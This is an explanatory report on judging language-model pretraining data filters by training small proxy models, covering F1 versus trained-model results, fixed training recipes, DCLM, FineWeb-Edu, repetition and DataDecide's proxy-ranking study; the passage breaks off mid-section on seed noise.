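# Judging Data Filters by Training Proxy Models on Filtered Corpora

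## What it means to judge a filter by the model it produces

A corpus filter is a rule or classifier that scores each document in a language model's training corpus and removes those on the wrong side of a threshold. Developers use such filters to raise the quality of the text a model learns from and, more recently, to keep dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, out of it. One way to find out whether a filter works is to train a model on the documents that remain and test it. A model trained only for this purpose is called a proxy model and is usually small. The full-scale model for which the developer must choose a corpus is called the target model.

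A language model assigns probabilities to the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. It acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when a training program goes through billions or trillions of tokens. The program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make each actual next token more probable. Much of this text comes from the web. One common source, the web archive Common Crawl, holds around 250 billion pages and adds 3 to 5 billion each month, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024). That is too many for people to read, so software sorts them.

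In Albalak and colleagues' scheme, every such filter has two parts. A utility function assigns each document a number, and a selection mechanism uses that number to decide whether to keep the document. The function may count tokens, with a rule that drops any document of ten tokens or fewer. It may also estimate how likely a page is to be a Wikipedia article, with a rule that keeps only pages scoring above a threshold of 0.9.

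Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) describe the usual way to build a quality filter in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. An engineer takes a small set of trusted documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages, converts each into a vector of numbers, and fits a classifier that separates the two sets. The classifier scores every page in the corpus from 0 to 1 by how closely it resembles the trusted set, and the engineer keeps the top-scoring fraction, such as a tenth. A hazard filter instead scores pages for harmfulness and removes those above a threshold. With either filter, a stricter threshold removes more of the unwanted text but also more of the wanted text.

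### Checking labels and training models

The cheaper way to judge a filter involves no pretraining. The developer collects a few hundred or a few thousand documents with reference labels, from human readers or from a large language model, and compares the filter's decisions with them. For a hazard filter, precision is the share of removed documents that deserved removal. Recall is the share of documents deserving removal that the filter did remove. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean:

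F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that match the labels, can mislead when one class is rare. If 5% of pages are good, a filter that rejects every page is still 95% accurate. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), which describes the development of an Arabic language model, reports that two of its three quality classifiers had high accuracy but an F1 of 0 on one set of pages.

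Reference labels also have faults. The classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, a public corpus of educational web pages, was trained to imitate a large language model's scores, which run from 0 to 5. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, asked human annotators to score 100 pages by the same criteria, and the annotators' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's. The researchers chose pages whose classifier scores changed most when a model reworded them in the style of Wikipedia, so the gap may be smaller across the whole corpus. Still, a filter that agrees closely with its labels can reproduce their errors.

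The more expensive way to judge a filter is to train a model on the filtered corpus. This is also closer to the filter's purpose. Albalak and colleagues define data selection by an objective that the developer computes on the resulting model, without reference to labels. The comparison requires at least two models that differ only in their training corpora. This remains current practice. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compares classifiers by training 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, and finds that changing the classifier design or text-embedding model affects benchmark results only modestly.

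The two methods can disagree because labels describe a document's topic, which doesn't determine how much a model learns from it. Rathi and Radford (2026) acknowledge this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Their classifier marks medical text as an approximation to text that makes a model better at medicine, but some of the marked text will teach a model little, and some unmarked text will teach it a good deal. They cite GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which learned some basic French from English pages that contained an occasional French phrase. Anyone labelling those pages by language would have called them English, so a filter that removed French pages would have scored well against those labels while leaving the French phrases in the training data.

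In Rathi and Radford's own results, the classifier with the higher F1 was the worse filter. On held-out text, their document classifier reached an F1 of 0.941 and their token classifier 0.894. These scores are not strictly comparable because they count different units, but a developer choosing by F1 alone would have picked the document classifier. Yet when Rathi and Radford trained models of 521 million parameters, token filtering did the same damage to medical performance as document filtering and harmed biology performance less. Two other papers report similar reversals. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) found that the filter closest to human judgement produced a weaker model than several crude word-pair classifiers did. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) made a hazard filter worse by adding the classifier with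 the best F1.

F1 still has some use. Rathi and Radford found that, among classifiers of one kind, better classifiers filtered more effectively. F1 is a reasonable way to discard bad candidates but a poor way to choose between good ones of different designs.

### Scores, loss and compute

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Most benchmarks for models fresh from pretraining are multiple-choice, because open-ended tasks give little useful signal on small models. Random guessing gets an average of 25% right with four options, 50% with two, and 20% with five. This chance level, rather than zero, is the baseline for judging a score. On 400 four-option questions, scores from guessing have a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, so a score of 28% is only weak evidence that a model does better than chance.

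*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) illustrates two common ways to put such a question to a model, using a school science item on the main material of the Earth's core. In the ordinary format, the model receives the question and four lettered options (basalt, iron, magma, quartz), and the tester checks whether "B" is the most probable next letter. In cloze scoring, the tester leaves out the list, places each answer after the question separately, and takes the one to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities simply because they are longer, so testers usually divide the logarithm of the probability by the number of characters or tokens, or compare the answer's probability with and without the question. Cloze scoring cannot deal properly with an option such as "none of the above", but small models often need it because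 they have not yet learned to connect a letter with the answer beside it.

Testers can also skip questions altogether and measure how well a model predicts a text. The loss is the average, over the T tokens of the text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t | all earlier tokens)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, L. A loss of 2 means a perplexity of about 7.4, which is roughly the uncertainty of an even choice among seven tokens. Lower is better for both. Loss is useful when multiple-choice scores are no better than chance. Rathi and Radford got no signal from question sets on their smaller models, so they compared losses on medical and biological articles instead.

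However, loss and benchmark scores do not always improve together. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models of 350 million parameters on ever more strictly filtered text. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science, generally rose as the filter became stricter. Loss on the trusted documents, which the filter had used as its examples of good text, first fell and then rose for most of the trusted sets they tried, and for two of them it ended up higher than with no filter. The best threshold can therefore depend on which measure is used.

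Cost explains why developers use small models for all this. Training takes roughly

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

arithmetic operations, about two per parameter and token to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment. At the smallest scale that Li and colleagues offer, 412 million parameters and 8.2 billion tokens, this comes to 2.0 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 26 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. A model of 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens takes 5.7 × 10²¹ operations and 3,700 hours. Twenty candidate filters cost 520 chip-hours at the small scale and 74,000 at the large one.

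### Three things that go by the name of "proxy"

The small model stands in for a large one. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, write that data teams at the leading AI companies routinely rely on this substitution, and show how it can fail. The researchers trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of a corpus that differed in how strictly duplicates had been removed. Slightly increasing the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters, reversed the ranking of the two versions. If a ranking changes that easily at one model size, there is little reason to trust it at another.

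A benchmark score is used as a measure of a capability, but it also depends on the question format. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models the same questions with lettered options and with cloze scoring. On MMLU, a test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, average accuracy was 63.6% with lettered options and 40.1% with cloze scoring. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the likeliest continuation of a passage, it was 34.4% with lettered options and 70.8% with cloze scoring. Since the models and questions were the same, these gaps came from the format alone. A filter that removed all text laid out as lettered questions might therefore lower a model's lettered MMLU score without reducing its knowledge of the subjects.

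Studies of hazardous text also use harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, is a public set of 4,157 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, could not publish a list of real weapons knowledge, so they wrote questions on its precursors, components and related topics. In their reading, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a study of filtering for biological risk, also tests knowledge that is not unsafe in itself. Rathi and Radford used medicine, which is further from weapons knowledge, because they could not train models large enough to show any actual dangerous capability.

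Each of these substitutions can fail while the others hold. Training at full scale does away with the need for a small model, yet leaves the benchmark as sensitive to format as before. A perfect test of ordinary virology could still miss the few facts that matter for a weapon. And a result about medicine might hold at every size and on every test of medicine, and not carry over to a field where the relevant text is rarer or harder to recognise. (Some writers, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz among them, also call the filter's own classifier a proxy, since it imitates a larger model's labels. That is a fourth thing again.)

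The risk grows once developers select filters by their scores. Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts that the economist Charles Goodhart proposed the law in 1975, after central banks adopted monetary statistics as targets and saw their relation to inflation break down. The amount of harm depends on the gap between the measure and the goal. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) construct a case of over-optimisation in which that gap is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large discrepancies are not especially rare.

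### How the better F1 can give the worse model

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants a model that cannot explain how to pick a lock. The corpus has 10,000 documents, of which 1,000 are about locks. Of those, 900 are news items, advertisements or shop pages, and 100 are manuals. The reference label is "about locks".

Filter A uses a classifier trained on news and advertisements. It removes all 900 thin pages and 50 unrelated ones, but misses every manual because the manuals are about pins, springs and tension and seldom mention locksmiths or keys. Filter B removes all 100 manuals, only 600 of the thin pages, and 200 unrelated ones.

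The developer then trains one model on each corpus and gives each model a four-option multiple-choice test on lock-picking whose answers appear only in the manuals. Suppose the model trained on the whole corpus learns the answers to 60% of the questions and guesses the rest. Its expected score is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25, or 70%.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Manuals left | Expected test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
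| No filter | – | – | – | 100 | 70% |
| Filter A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 100 | 70% |
| Filter B | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0 | 25% |

Filter A has a much higher F1 than filter B, but the model trained on its output answers lock-picking questions as well as one trained on unfiltered text. The model trained on filter B's output scores at chance on those questions. Filter B also removes 200 unrelated pages, compared with A's 50, but that is about 2% of the unrelated text, and the model's general scores will hardly change if other pages cover the same material.

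F1 gives every document the same weight, so missing a manual lowers filter A's score no more than missing an advertisement. A developer could fix this by weighting each document by how much a model learns from it, but nobody knows those weights before training a model. If the answers had been spread evenly over all 1,000 documents about locks, filter A would have left a tenth of the answers in the corpus and filter B three tenths, and F1 would probably have ranked the filters correctly.

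## Comparing corpora under one fixed training recipe

In the lock-picking example, only the filters could have caused the gap between the two test scores, because the two models were alike in everything else. Real training runs differ in many ways unless the developer prevents it. A fixed recipe uses the same architecture, token budget and training settings for every corpus, so that only the data differ.

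The developer applies each candidate filter to the same pool of raw documents, then trains a model from scratch on a set number of tokens drawn from the documents that filter keeps. The architecture, batch size, learning-rate schedule and tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) stay the same for every model. The developer then runs all the models on the same tests in the same format and ranks the filters by their models' scores.

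### What each fixed element controls for

Using a common pool separates the effect of the filter from that of the raw text. The raw text can vary because different tools extract different text from the HTML of the same web page. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, trained one model on the plain text that Common Crawl supplies and another on text that the tool trafilatura extracted from the original pages. The second model was clearly better, even before any quality filter was applied. Published corpora often start from different raw text, so comparing two of them directly mixes the effect of the filter with that of the source. For this reason, *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025) reran the classifier behind DCLM-Baseline, a well-known corpus, on its own pool and kept the 1.5 trillion tokens with the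 best scores, instead of using the published corpus. Similarly, *AICC* (2025) compares a new extraction tool with another by passing the output of both through identical filters.

The token budget keeps training compute equal. Without it, a filter that kept more text could win merely because its model trained for longer.

The architecture and settings matter about as much as the data do. *open-sci-ref-0.01* (2025), a set of reference models for such comparisons, includes models of 1.7 billion parameters trained on C4, an older web corpus, and on FineWeb-Edu. Hugging Face, the company behind FineWeb, had already trained models of that size on the same two corpora. The average benchmark scores were:

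| | C4 | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's recipe, 350 billion tokens | 50.6% | 54.1% |
| open-sci-ref's recipe, 300 billion tokens | 54.8% | 54.9% |

Comparing C4's score in the lower row with FineWeb-Edu's in the upper row would make C4 look like the better corpus. FineWeb-Edu leads within both rows, but its lead shrinks from 3.5 points to 0.1. A fixed recipe makes the comparison fair, but the result may not hold under another recipe, since a change as small as a new learning rate can alter it.

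Fixing the benchmarks in advance stops a developer from choosing, for each filter, the ones on which it happens to do well. The developer also needs a rule for combining the scores. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2026) uses the average rank across benchmarks as its main measure. On 13 Chinese benchmarks, the multilingual classifier averaged 42.4% accuracy, against 41.9% for a Chinese-only classifier and 40.2% for no filter. Their average ranks were 1.31, 1.77 and 2.85. Ranks highlight a small lead that recurs on most tests, but they can also exaggerate a trivial one, so the paper also reports accuracy.

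### DataComp

The protocol comes from work on images. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco et al., 2023) fixed the training code and compute and invited new datasets, whereas machine-learning contests usually fix the dataset and invite new algorithms. Participants chose a subset of 12.8 billion captioned images from Common Crawl, trained a CLIP model on it (a model that learns to match images with captions), and ran the model on 38 tests. A second track allowed data from outside the pool. The researchers had already removed near-copies of test images, about 3% of the downloaded data, so that no filter could gain by keeping them. The contest had four scales, at which a run took from 4 to about 40,000 hours on an A100 chip.

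To compare filters that keep different amounts of data, the researchers fixed the number of training examples the model sees. They did not fix the size of the final dataset because that is one of the things a filter decides. If one filter keeps 6.4 billion pairs and another keeps 3.2 billion, then at the largest scale the first model makes two passes over its data and the second makes four.

Trained on the unfiltered pool, the largest model correctly classified 72.3% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test. The best filter kept 1.4 billion pairs, about a ninth of the pool, and the model trained on them reached 79.2%. Gadre and colleagues also trained on random subsets of various sizes. A random subset repeats during training as often as a filtered set of the same size, but its pairs are chosen at random. None of these subsets beat the full pool, and small ones did much worse. The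 benefit of filtering therefore came from the choice of pairs, and it outweighed the harm from repeating them. At the smallest scale, however, the filter that did best at the largest scale produced a model that averaged 14.4% across all tests, compared with 17.3% for a looser filter.

### DCLM

Li, Fang and colleagues applied the protocol to text in *DataComp-LM*, or DCLM. Their pool contains 240 trillion tokens, extracted from all of Common Crawl before 2023. The benchmark has five scales, the largest using a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 276 billion training tokens. In the filtering track, participants select documents from a random subset of the pool whose size depends on the scale. In the mixing track, they may add other sources, such as Wikipedia or code, and choose the proportions.

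The full test suite has 53 tasks. A core set of 22 gives usable signal even on small models, and MMLU has a score of its own. An ordinary average over such a suite would be hard to read, because guessing earns 50% on some tasks and almost nothing on others. DCLM uses centred accuracy, which puts guessing at 0 and a perfect score at 1:

centred accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

A score of 40% on four-option questions and a score of 60% on two-option questions both become 0.2. A model that does worse than chance gets a negative number.

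The researchers then used this setup to build a corpus, DCLM-Baseline. They first applied the filtering rules from an earlier corpus, RefinedWeb, which discard pages that are not in English, are repetitive or lack ordinary English words. Next they removed near-duplicates, and finally they applied a classifier. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found that 13% of the tokens in a sample of the pool remained after the RefinedWeb rules and 2.1% after the whole procedure.

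The classifier is a fastText model, which adds up learned weights for the words and word pairs on a page and is fast enough to run on trillions of tokens. Li, Fang and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 documents. Half were ordinary web pages. The other half served as examples of good text and came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by language models, and from popular posts on the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. Both sources consist largely of questions with clear answers, like most benchmarks.

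This choice of examples was less obvious than Wikipedia or books, but results under the fixed recipe justified it. At 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens, the centred score on the 22 core tasks was 41.0% with the question-and-answer examples, 37.5% with a mixture of Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit, and 35.7% with Wikipedia alone. The researchers chose the threshold the same way. Keeping the top 10% of documents gave 41.0%, the top 15% gave 39.8% and the top 20% gave 38.7%.

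The finished corpus has about 3.8 trillion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from this corpus with some mathematics and code added, scored 64% on MMLU. That was 6.6 points above MAP-Neo, the best earlier model with fully public data, with 40% less compute. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% with 6.6 times as much compute as the 7-billion-parameter model. The three models differ in architecture and settings as well as data, so these comparisons don't hold the training recipe fixed. They are good evidence that a corpus chosen using small models can support a strong large model, but they only weakly indicate how much of that strength comes from the filter.

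### FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu

Penedo and colleagues ran the protocol at each step in building FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. They trained test models with 1.71 billion parameters, using about 28 billion tokens to compare filters and 350 billion to compare some forms of deduplication and confirm cumulative gains. For each version of the corpus, they trained two models, using different random samples of the text and different random starting parameters, and averaged the scores. In total, they trained more than 70 models, which took an estimated 80,000 H100 GPU-hours.

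They chose benchmarks for early signal, meaning that a small model partway through a short run should already give a readable score. A benchmark qualified if its scores

- varied little between models trained on different samples of the same corpus,
- rose more or less steadily during training, and
- stood above chance at this model size.

Eight benchmarks qualified, including HellaSwag, ARC and MMLU, and the researchers cut the long ones to 1,000 questions. A score near 35% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and some of the gains they acted on were no larger than that, so they had to average over tests and runs. They derived 16 candidate rules from more than 50 statistics about web pages, tried each on 28 billion tokens, and kept three, on punctuation, duplicated lines and very short lines. Together, these removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score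 by about 1%.

Penedo and colleagues first removed near-duplicate pages across all 96 of their crawls, working back from the newest. A model trained on the remaining text was hardly better than one trained with the duplicates left in. They then took a single crawl from 2013 and trained one model on the text that had been kept and another on the text that had been discarded, after removing duplicates within the discarded text. The model trained on the discarded text was better. Samples of the kept pages contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted text. When the researchers instead removed duplicates within each crawl separately, the resulting model scored as well as one trained on RefinedWeb.

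FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that passes an educational classifier. To build the classifier, the researchers had Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. They prompted it to add up the score one criterion at a time and to focus on primary and middle-school teaching, so that it would not simply favor technical papers. Running Llama on all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb would have taken far too much compute, so the classifier is a linear regression that predicts Llama's score from an embedding, a vector of numbers that a small existing model computes for each page. The researchers fitted the regression on 410,000 of the scored pages and checked it on the other 50,000. Scoring all of FineWeb with it still took 6,000 chip-hours.

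They chose the threshold by comparing the benchmark results of models trained on data filtered at several cut-offs. A minimum score of 3 gave the best balance between knowledge and reasoning tests, where strict filtering improves results, and tests such as HellaSwag, where it may not. The classifier's F1 at that cut-off was 82%, but they based the choice on the benchmark results. About 1.3 trillion tokens remained, a little under a tenth of FineWeb.

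After 350 billion tokens of training, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU and 57% on ARC, while the model trained on FineWeb scored 33% and 46%. Penedo and colleagues describe these as relative improvements of about 12% and 24%, but guessing alone gives 25%, and measured from that baseline each score rose by about half. The FineWeb-Edu model also had lower perplexity on Wikipedia, academic papers and code, while the FineWeb model had lower perplexity on general web pages and social media. A developer whose tests resembled social media posts more than school exams might therefore have preferred FineWeb.

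The MMLU figure also shows why the recipe should include the test format. Hugging Face's own 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, scored 25% on MMLU, exactly chance, when *open-sci-ref-0.01* tested it. This is probably because the test used the lettered format, which small models handle worse than cloze scoring. Whether a benchmark gives early signal therefore depends on its format and the model's size.

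### The corpora that came after

The high-quality portion of Nemotron-CC is now the strongest of the widely compared open English corpora. Nvidia describes the full Nemotron-CC as 6.3 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, including 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens, which a language model wrote or rewrote. In Nvidia's own comparison, 8-billion-parameter models were each trained on 1 trillion tokens. The model trained on the high-quality portion averaged 60.1% on ten tasks, against 57.0% for DCLM-Baseline and 53.2% for FineWeb-Edu. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a study of model architectures, cites these figures as its reason for training all 64 of its models on the same corpus. The 7-point spread between corpora is larger than the gain from the architectural change the paper studies.

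*open-sci-ref-0.01* independently found the same order. It trained models of four sizes on eight corpora, and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models for 1 trillion tokens on each of the three best. The last column below averages the published scores on the nine tests other than MMLU and CommonsenseQA.

| Corpus | All 11 tests | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | Other nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC, high-quality portion | 66% | 50% | 62% | 68% |
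| DCLM-Baseline | 57% | 24% | 19% | 65% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 56% | 26% | 20% | 64% |

About three quarters of Nemotron-CC's lead over DCLM-Baseline comes from two tests on which models trained on the other corpora scored no better than chance. *open-sci-ref-0.01* suggests that Nemotron-CC's synthetic text contains many instruction-like samples, which teach a small model to handle multiple-choice questions. On the other nine tests the lead is just under 3 points, so the overall lead overstates the difference in knowledge between the models.

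Nemotron-CC contains synthetic text as well as filtered pages, so its win over DCLM-Baseline does not show that its classifiers choose better pages. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) comes closer to a comparison of filters. It applies the competing filters within each of two pools, one of which is Nemotron-CC with its synthetic text, and draws new examples of ordinary text from Nemotron-CC for DCLM's classifier. Each filter keeps the top 10% of tokens, except that Nemotron-CC's own high-quality portion is used whole because its quality grades come in steps and allow no exact 10% cut.

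The methods of 2024 remain in use. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a Japanese project's language models, describes rebuilding FineWeb-Edu with the original instructions but with an openly licensed model instead of Llama as the annotator. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) tests a new educational filter by changing only the web text in a published recipe. Its models have 1 billion parameters and train on 45 billion tokens, of which 10% are mathematics, 20% are code and 70% are web text. The web text is either the new filter's output, FineWeb-Edu or a blend with DCLM.

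A more radical approach is to replace web pages entirely with synthetic text. *It's All Training* (2026) compares one such corpus, SYNTH, with English Wikipedia and FinePDFs-Edu, a collection of educational PDFs, by training a 600-million-parameter model on each. The Wikipedia and FinePDFs-Edu models could not give valid multiple-choice answers after pretraining, so both received extra training on conversations and exam questions. This extra training departed from the fixed recipe in their favour, but the SYNTH model still led by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 on open-ended ones. The comparison did not include Nemotron-CC or DCLM-Baseline, so it does not show whether SYNTH would beat the current leader.

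### When a strict filter forces repetition

Under a fixed training recipe, two filters that keep different amounts of text can lead to different amounts of repetition. Suppose the training budget is 100 billion tokens, and one filter keeps 100 billion tokens while a stricter one keeps 10 billion. The first model trains on its corpus once, and the second trains on its corpus ten times. A difference in their performance could then reflect repetition as well as text quality.

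DCLM mostly avoids repetition by providing a large pool. At the 138-billion-token scale, participants choose from 7.85 trillion tokens, about 57 times what the model will read, and the ratio is the same at the other scales. A filter can therefore discard 98% of the text without repeating any. In DataComp's filtering track, the pool is exactly as large as the training budget, so every filter causes repetition. Turki and colleagues, who trained on 103 billion tokens, kept repetition to two passes in most languages but did not have enough Arabic. They made ten passes over the Arabic text with a filter that kept 10% of it and five with one that kept 20%, so their comparison of the two thresholds in Arabic is confounded by the difference in repetition.

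*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that further passes over the same text still help, with diminishing returns. In *It's All Training*, the Wikipedia model was trained for about 17 passes over its corpus and the PDF model for about 1.2, but SYNTH led both by about the same margin, so repetition cannot explain its lead.

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, tested the difficult case directly. DCLM-Baseline is roughly the best tenth of the text that passes the RefinedWeb rules. They compared ten passes over the smaller corpus with one pass over the larger, at the same total number of tokens. The outcome depended on weight decay, a setting that pulls the model's parameters towards zero and so discourages it from memorising its training text. For models of 12.6 billion parameters and 252 billion tokens, the centred scores on DCLM's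 22 core tasks were:

| Passes over DCLM-Baseline | Standard weight decay | Doubled weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 54.1% | 54.6% |
| 5 | 53.2% | 53.9% |
| 10 | 48.9% | 52.3% |

Ten passes over DCLM-Baseline beat one pass over the RefinedWeb text when weight decay was doubled, but not at the standard value. The standard value was the best one for a single pass over either corpus, so it was not chosen to disadvantage the smaller corpus.

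A developer in this position can keep every setting fixed, which handicaps the stricter filter, or tune weight decay separately for each corpus, which gives up the single recipe. Tuning seems better, provided that each corpus gets the same amount, because the developer of a target model would tune weight decay too. The procedure for choosing the settings then stays fixed. A third option is to equalise the share that each filter keeps, which cleanly tests which filter ranks documents better but doesn't help in deciding how strict to be. DataComp's random subsets are useful alongside any of these options because they show how much repetition lowers performance when the text is no better than average.

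The proxy model should also repeat its text about as often as the target model will. In the published FineWeb-Edu comparison, the proxy models trained on 350 billion tokens, so they had no need to repeat any of the dataset's 1.3 trillion. A target model trained on 15 trillion tokens could go through all of FineWeb once but would have to go through FineWeb-Edu more than eleven times, which the comparison does not cover. To imitate this with a budget of 28 billion tokens, a developer would give the proxy model 28 billion distinct tokens of FineWeb but only about 2.4 billion of FineWeb-Edu. Mohri and colleagues likewise shrank the pool and its filtered versions together, and found that with enough compute the unfiltered pool overtook every filter they tried.

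## When a small model's verdict holds for a large one

A fixed training recipe ranks corpora for one model size and one group of settings. The developer needs the ranking for the target model, which may be a hundred times larger and which they will probably train only once. To find out whether the two rankings agree, researchers have to train large models on every corpus, including those the small models ranked last. Until recently, the usual evidence for choosing a corpus with small models was that a large model trained on it turned out well, which doesn't show whether another corpus would have done better.

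### Measuring agreement

Decision accuracy is the share of corpus pairs that the proxy and the target put in the same order:

decision accuracy = pairs in the same order / all pairs

Tossing a coin for each pair would give 50% on average. Kendall's tau, a standard rank correlation, carries the same information on a scale from −1 to 1. If there are no ties, it equals 2 × decision accuracy − 1. Spearman's rank correlation instead uses the difference d between each corpus's rank under the proxy and its rank under the target. For n corpora it is

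ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose a developer has four corpora and two candidate proxies, with these benchmark scores:

| | Corpus A | Corpus B | Corpus C | Corpus D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 56% | 50% | 49% | 48% |
| Proxy 1 | 33% | 35% | 31% | 30% |
| Proxy 2 | 35% | 33% | 30% | 31% |

Proxy 1 swaps A and B, and proxy 2 swaps C and D. Each ranks five of the six pairs correctly, so both have a decision accuracy of 83%, a tau of 0.67 and a Spearman correlation of 0.8. But a developer who follows proxy 1 will choose B and lose 6 points on the target model, while one who follows proxy 2 will choose A and lose nothing. The loss from choosing the wrong corpus is called regret, and neither decision accuracy nor rank correlation measures it.

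### DataDecide

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, is the largest public test of proxy rankings. The team trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. A seed determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. The corpora included C4, FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Dolma (an open mixture of web pages, code and other sources), along with versions that differed in quality filter, threshold or mixing proportions. Each model was trained on 100 tokens per parameter, and one rule set the learning rate and batch size for each model size. The target ranking came from the billion-parameter models' accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks with cloze scoring, averaged over the three seeds. The project took about 820,000 H100-hours.

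Comparing the results of 150-million-parameter models put about 80% of the 300 corpus pairs in the correct order. The number of training tokens rises in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute rises with the square of model size, and a 150-million-parameter run uses about 2% of the compute of a billion-parameter one. Decision accuracy, the share of pairs ordered correctly, rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute. A larger model stopped partway through training predicted the order as well as a smaller model trained to completion with the same compute.

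The compute needed for useful rankings varied greatly by benchmark. On ARC-Easy, proxies needed 100,000 times less than the target. They needed far more on HellaSwag, and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the only rankings better than guessing came from partly trained versions of the target models.

The choice of metric mattered most for the smallest models. Accuracy on a question improves only when the right answer becomes the most probable option, but the probability of the right answer can rise long before that. When Magnusson and colleagues ranked corpora by this probability, MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming tests became more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the target's compute. The summed probability of all the options worked about as well, perhaps because it reflects how much text on the subject the model was trained on. Accuracy became the better predictor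 once the proxy had more than about a tenth of the target's compute. Two mathematics tests were nearly unpredictable with either metric. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), which uses the same 25 corpora, describes loss on general text as a poor predictor of benchmark results.

A ranking at one size must be wrong whenever one corpus overtakes another on the way to the target size. In principle, a developer can foresee this by training several sizes and extrapolating. The method that Magnusson and colleagues used first fits a curve for the loss L as a function of compute C, and then one for accuracy as a function of loss:

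L(C) = A / C^α + E

accuracy(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each corpus. None of the eight variants they tried gave better decisions than ranking at a single size with the same compute. This suggests that few corpora truly changed rank within this range, or that errors in the fits cancelled the advantage. The fitted trends often crossed, but noise made real crossings hard to identify.

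A proxy with 80% decision accuracy can still pick a bad corpus. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026), an audit of the same models, points out that a proxy could rank the worst of the 25 corpora first, order the rest perfectly, and get only 24 of the 300 pairs wrong. Its decision accuracy would be 92%, higher than any real proxy size achieved, but a developer who chose its top-ranked corpus would lose 7.6 points, the entire gap between the best and worst corpora. In the actual results, proxy sizes with higher decision accuracy usually had lower regret too, with a rank correlation of 0.82. Still, a developer with enough compute would be wise to test the top few corpora again at a larger size before choosing one.

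### Noise from random seeds

Two models trained on the same corpus with the same settings but different random seeds get different scores. Magnusson and colleagues found that, for some corpora, the scores of billion-parameter models had standard deviations of up to 2 points on most tasks. If two corpora with that much noise are compared using one run each, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √2 × 2, or about 2.8 points. Averaging three runs per corpus reduces it to about 1.6. A one-point lead on a single benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one corpus is better, although an average over many benchmarks is less noisy.

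Repeating every run with new seeds multiplies the cost, but a developer can estimate the noise without doing so. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained ten billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting parameters and ten that differed only in the order of their data. Both kinds of variation closely tracked how much a score moved between the last few saved checkpoints of a single run. (On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, one model's score ranged over 1.7 points across its last 30 checkpoints.) The researchers then defined

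signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score across corpora

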